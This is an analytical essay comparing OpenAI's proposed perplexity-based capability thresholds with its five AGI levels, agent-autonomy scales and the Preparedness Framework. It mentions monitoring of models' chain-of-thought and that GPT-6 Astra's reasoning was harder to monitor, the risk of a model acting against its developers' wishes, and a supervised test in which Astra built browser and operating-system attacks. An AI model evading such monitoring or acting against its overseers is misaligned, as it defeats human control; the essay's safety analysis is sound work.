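On November 22, 2026, OpenAI proposed tracking progress with a number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a developer gives the model text it hasn't seen in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

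log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, equivalent to choosing among slightly fewer than three equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 would have a log-perplexity of 0.63 and a perplexity of 1.88.

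OpenAI published its figures as log-perplexity on its internal code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki associated with them. The middle column below converts each figure into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
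|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 held fluent conversations |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 made productive use of chains of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet identify |

The model behind the mathematical breakthroughs gave the correct token a typical probability only seven percentage points higher than GPT-4 did. Pachocki stressed that it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which probabilities.

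In a separate statement, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it, alongside other evaluations, to set a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Pachocki wanted them to commit to staying below a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's chain of thought. The statement doesn't include a number for that limit.

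A perplexity threshold is a very different tool from the five levels. Each level's name describes what AI can do, and OpenAI has announced after the fact that it reached some of them. Reaching a level doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything. The public can learn almost nothing about what a model can do from a perplexity threshold, but developers can check during training whether they are approaching it, and under the proposal they would have to stop there if their safeguards weren't ready. Nobody would have to decide whether the model is an agent, an innovator or AGI to apply the threshold.

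The two scales can also show different amounts of progress. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In that period OpenAI released o1 and Operator and said that it had reached Level 2 and begun to enter Level 3. Those gains came mostly from training after the models had learned to predict text, and perplexity does not capture them. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness and noted that developers use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach.

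The weakness would matter greatly for a cap on perplexity. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models improve about half as fast as usual when their perplexity stays the same. If this also holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether it would, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the other methods.

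*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers, either. Take ten questions with two possible answers each. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 every time gets all ten right, with a log-perplexity of 0.67. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions and 0.2 on the tenth gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.21.

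Comparing models from different companies is at least possible. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft could make this comparison because OpenAI let it use the same test data and the two companies divide text into tokens the same way. Other developers would first have to agree on a common test.

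They would also have to get better at monitoring, the main condition OpenAI proposed for passing the first threshold. But OpenAI reported on its launch page that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra could solve problems with fewer written steps.

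## Objections to the levels as a measure of progress

Goldman questioned the five levels in Fortune the day after Bloomberg reported them, and a longer critique followed on July 15, 2024. Later research on AI agents exposed further problems with the levels.

### No place for AGI

Goldman complained that a scale for tracking progress toward AGI doesn't include AGI. She suspected that this suited OpenAI, which could keep quiet about how close it was and then announce a sudden breakthrough that let it skip a level or two. At the time, reaching AGI would have freed OpenAI's technology from the Microsoft license.

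Part of this came true. Until September 2026, nobody at OpenAI seems to have publicly claimed more than a first step into Level 3. Then Brockman told reporters he thought AGI had arrived, and headlines such as TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeated the company's new phrase. But the AGI clause had apparently ended by then, so OpenAI gained no contractual advantage.

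In OpenAI's defense, a scale can be useful without a defined endpoint. A physiotherapist can record how far a patient walks each week without defining "recovered." People also disagree so much about AGI that assigning it to one level would have restarted the argument Altman wanted to avoid.

This is a good defense of using the levels for the purpose OpenAI gave on X, tracking AI progress in general. It fails for the purpose Bloomberg reported, tracking progress toward AGI. Goldman is right about that use, because nobody can tell from the list whether Level 3 is close to AGI or far from it.

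### Different kinds of ability

Davidmanheim (2024) argued in *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's "Human Level" Superintelligence Hierarchy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the five items are distinct applications, pathways or outcomes rather than levels. On an ordinary scale, each step up means more of the same thing, as with temperature or the percentiles in Google DeepMind's levels. It's hard to name anything that increases in this way from reasoners to agents to organizations. Many people who couldn't solve a doctoral student's problems can work for days without supervision, and many grocery stores, taxi companies and factories run well without employing anyone with a PhD.

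A list of different abilities can still work as a scale. Counting, adding and multiplying are different skills, but nearly every child who can multiply can also add and count, so a teacher who sees a child multiply can usually infer the other two. Social scientists call a list ordered this way a Guttman scale. OpenAI's levels would form one if every system at a given level also had the abilities below it. Davidmanheim doubted that OpenAI had grounds to expect this, but his examples come from people and companies, and AI could develop in a different order.

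Davidmanheim also complained that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although OpenAI was reportedly measuring "human-level" AI. He compared the levels with three kinds of superintelligence described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thought Level 2 arguably fit the first kind, a mind like a human's but faster. Level 4 might fit the second, a vastly smarter mind, and Level 5 seemed to fit the third, a large group of lesser minds that perform far better together.

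This complaint is weaker. An AI that runs a taxi company as well as its present managers do isn't superintelligent, and o1 wasn't a faster human mind, since it failed at stacking blocks. Davidmanheim himself acknowledged that OpenAI might only mean systems as capable as people or human organizations, but Goldman asked where superintelligence was on the list. They could disagree because each level has a minimum but no maximum, so Level 5 includes both the AI that runs a taxi company and one that outperforms every company in the world.

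### Discovery before agents

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in October 2022, is a good test of whether the order of the levels holds. It searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two four-by-four grids takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49 when applied twice.

DeepMind turned the search into a one-player game that starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers representing the calculation. Each move subtracts a simpler block and corresponds to one multiplication, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a solution with 47 moves for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. Nobody had improved on 49 in that setting for more than 50 years.

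AlphaTensor made a discovery about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it couldn't hold a conversation, answer a physics question or book a table. Going by the wording "makes new inventions," it had reached Level 4 without reaching Levels 1, 2 or 3.

OpenAI could reply that its list describes general-purpose AI, and that specialized programs have often been far ahead in one narrow area. Altman's version of Level 4 also excludes AlphaTensor, because people had worked out what to look for and turned the search into a game. This reply is reasonable, and OpenAI's general-purpose models first showed the abilities in roughly the expected order, from o1 to Operator to the mathematical results of 2026.

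But the order fails again if Level 3 means reliable work over several days. By November 2026, OpenAI's models had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet people still couldn't trust agents to work alone for several days. A model needs to find a proof only once, while an agent that handles someone's affairs for a week has to avoid serious mistakes every day. Davidmanheim wrote in 2024 that it was unclear which of these abilities would come first. The levels are not a dependable Guttman scale, so a company that buys an "innovator" can't assume it is also getting a good agent.

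### Ability and permission

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that developers can choose how independently an agent works, whatever its abilities. An assistant that could do a week's work alone might still have to ask before every purchase because its developer requires it. They define five levels by the user's role, which changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer.

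To illustrate this, they imagine asking the same agent at every level to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent's model and tools don't change. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans the work and asks the user for comments. An observer can only read the agent's activity log or shut the agent off.

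Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator at the second of their five levels, where the user is a collaborator. Operator stopped for approvals partly because OpenAI had designed it to. If OpenAI had removed those stops, Operator would have worked alone for longer and looked closer to Level 3, but it would have been no more capable.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates what an AI system can do separately from how much autonomy it is allowed. Reviewers first rate the system's capability from C1 to C5. That rating limits how much autonomy they can allow, from A1 to A5, and they may allow less if the risks are high.

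One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can pursue a goal through many steps (C4), but a person has to supervise it (A3) because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It can complete tasks itself (C3) but may only give advice (A2), since engineers can't easily undo a mistake once equipment is down a well. These examples show that an employer may deliberately give a system less autonomy than it can handle, though two examples from one company don't prove that the method makes AI safer.

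Other scales treat independence in different ways:

| Scale | What changes from level to level | How it treats independence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels | The kind of activity | Mixes it with ability, especially at Levels 3 and 5 |
| Google DeepMind's levels | How many skilled adults the AI outperforms | Uses a separate scale, from tool to agent |
| Driving automation | How much of the driving the car does without a person | Makes it the main subject |
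| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Makes it the only subject |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ability on one scale, permission on another | Rates it separately, with ability as the limit |

Axios overlooked Google DeepMind's second scale when it wrote in 2024 that the company's levels, like OpenAI's, don't refer to autonomy.

Zheng and colleagues criticize the driving levels, too, for often combining ability and permission. At Level 2 of that scale, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away but has to take over when the car asks. A cautious manufacturer could therefore sell a very capable car as Level 2. But drivers can at least learn from the driving levels what they have to do, whereas users can't learn from OpenAI's Level 3 whether they can leave the system to work alone or have to stay near the computer.

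The best reply is that ability and independence are hard to separate completely, because people leave an agent alone once they have seen that it is reliable. Feng and colleagues' own proposal for testing agents supports this. An evaluator first runs an agent without help. If it succeeds too rarely, the evaluator lets a user approve its actions, then give it advice, and so on until it passes. The test measures the least help the agent needs, which depends heavily on its ability and not only on its developer's choices.

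That test also suggests that OpenAI could fix Level 3 by specifying several days of work, a success rate and the most help a user may give. Without these criteria, OpenAI can make an agent look more advanced by changing its permissions.

### Danger and safeguards

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks increase as people give up more control to an agent. They rank systems by who is in control and oppose building the highest kind, which can write and run its own code beyond limits people set. OpenAI's levels also lead toward AI that needs less human direction, but none includes a warning or requires a safeguard.

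OpenAI deals with danger in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023, seven months before Bloomberg reported the levels. The original version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

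The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards for a High model before releasing it, and for a Critical model even while developing it. If OpenAI hasn't worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs, it has to stop developing the model.

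These ratings and the five levels can give very different impressions of a model. Altman said that o1 had brought OpenAI to a new level, but o1 can't have scored above medium with its safeguards, because the rules at the time barred the release of any model that did. OpenAI didn't claim a new level for GPT-6 Astra, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra was the company's first model rated Critical in cybersecurity.

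In one test behind that rating, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI had to act on its findings before it finished rating Astra. On August 7, after determining that the model might be Critical, it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. The company also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, though the attack on Hugging Face was another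 reason for these steps. No claim about the five levels is known to have caused OpenAI similar delays or extra computing.

The framework also gives more information than the levels about AI research. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Astra was below this threshold on September 3, 2026. Three days later, OpenAI announced its automated research intern, which is consistent with that result because an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model at this threshold that OpenAI released to the public, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI didn't announce any change on the five levels in those months.

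OpenAI can reasonably use one document for abilities and another for danger. The objection that the levels don't measure danger is therefore weak, as long as people don't treat them as a safety measure. OpenAI made that mistake easier in July 2024 by announcing the levels alongside statements about safety.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the framework's 2025 version "clearly better" than the first but "totally inadequate," especially for the risk that a model acts against its developers' wishes. One complaint was that OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the document again.

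### OpenAI as its own judge

OpenAI wrote the levels and also decides when it has reached them. Because it needs investors, it has an obvious reason to judge its own progress generously. Goldman thought in 2024 that outsiders had no way of knowing how close OpenAI was to AGI, and that this might be "exactly the point."

OpenAI has been more restrained than one might expect. Altman overreached on Level 2, but the company hasn't publicly claimed Level 4, even though its mathematical results would support that claim under the level's looser wordings. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company can abandon its restraint when it needs money or a rival pulls ahead.

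The Preparedness Framework has the same weakness. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the company's board oversees the process. OpenAI can also change what it measures. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk.

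But outsiders have far more information when OpenAI rates a model under the framework, because OpenAI publishes definitions, test scores and some results from other organizations. The security company Irregular, for example, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results alone might not have justified the Critical rating that OpenAI gave Astra, which relied largely on OpenAI's own tests.

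A rating that brings extra burdens is more believable than one that brings only praise. But a "Critical" rating is also good publicity for a model's power, and TechSpot put it in the same headline as the "AGI era."

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, certify how autonomously an agent works. A developer would submit the agent with evidence for a particular level, and the outside body would run private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it gave the agent new tools or used it in a new setting.

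OpenAI could adopt a similar system for its levels, but it would first have to write criteria that others could test. The lack of such criteria is a bigger problem than the lack of a judge, because if OpenAI had published a clear test for Level 3, METR or a newspaper could have checked Altman's claim about Operator without the company's help.

### The levels as a forecast

OpenAI never presented the list as a finished measuring tool, as it made clear in a post on X quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). That is a good excuse for vague wording in July 2024, but a poor one more than two years later, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any criteria since.

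Altman called the levels a best guess at the order of events, so it may be fairer to judge them as a forecast. TechRadar thought the idea of levels made sense for any AI developer. A list of expected abilities can help people prepare even if it doesn't measure anything.

The first predictions came true quickly, but OpenAI had inside knowledge because it was partly predicting its own products. It released both o1 and Operator within seven months of the staff meeting. Around the time of the meeting, Reuters reported that the company was working on a project called Strawberry, which was meant to reason, plan ahead and do "deep research," as Axios noted.

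Level 4 was a riskier prediction. Skeptics in 2024 expected language models to stop improving before they reached human-level reasoning, while the list implied that they would go on to help with inventions. The list was right about this, at least in mathematics. A university that took it seriously in 2024 could have started planning for AI that does original research two years before OpenAI's largest mathematical results, but it wouldn't have known when to expect such AI or how far to trust it.

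Axios worried that AI companies might just be "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another." That is a fair criticism of "human-level problem-solving." But unlike "AGI," the terms "agents" and "innovators" showed people which new abilities to watch for.
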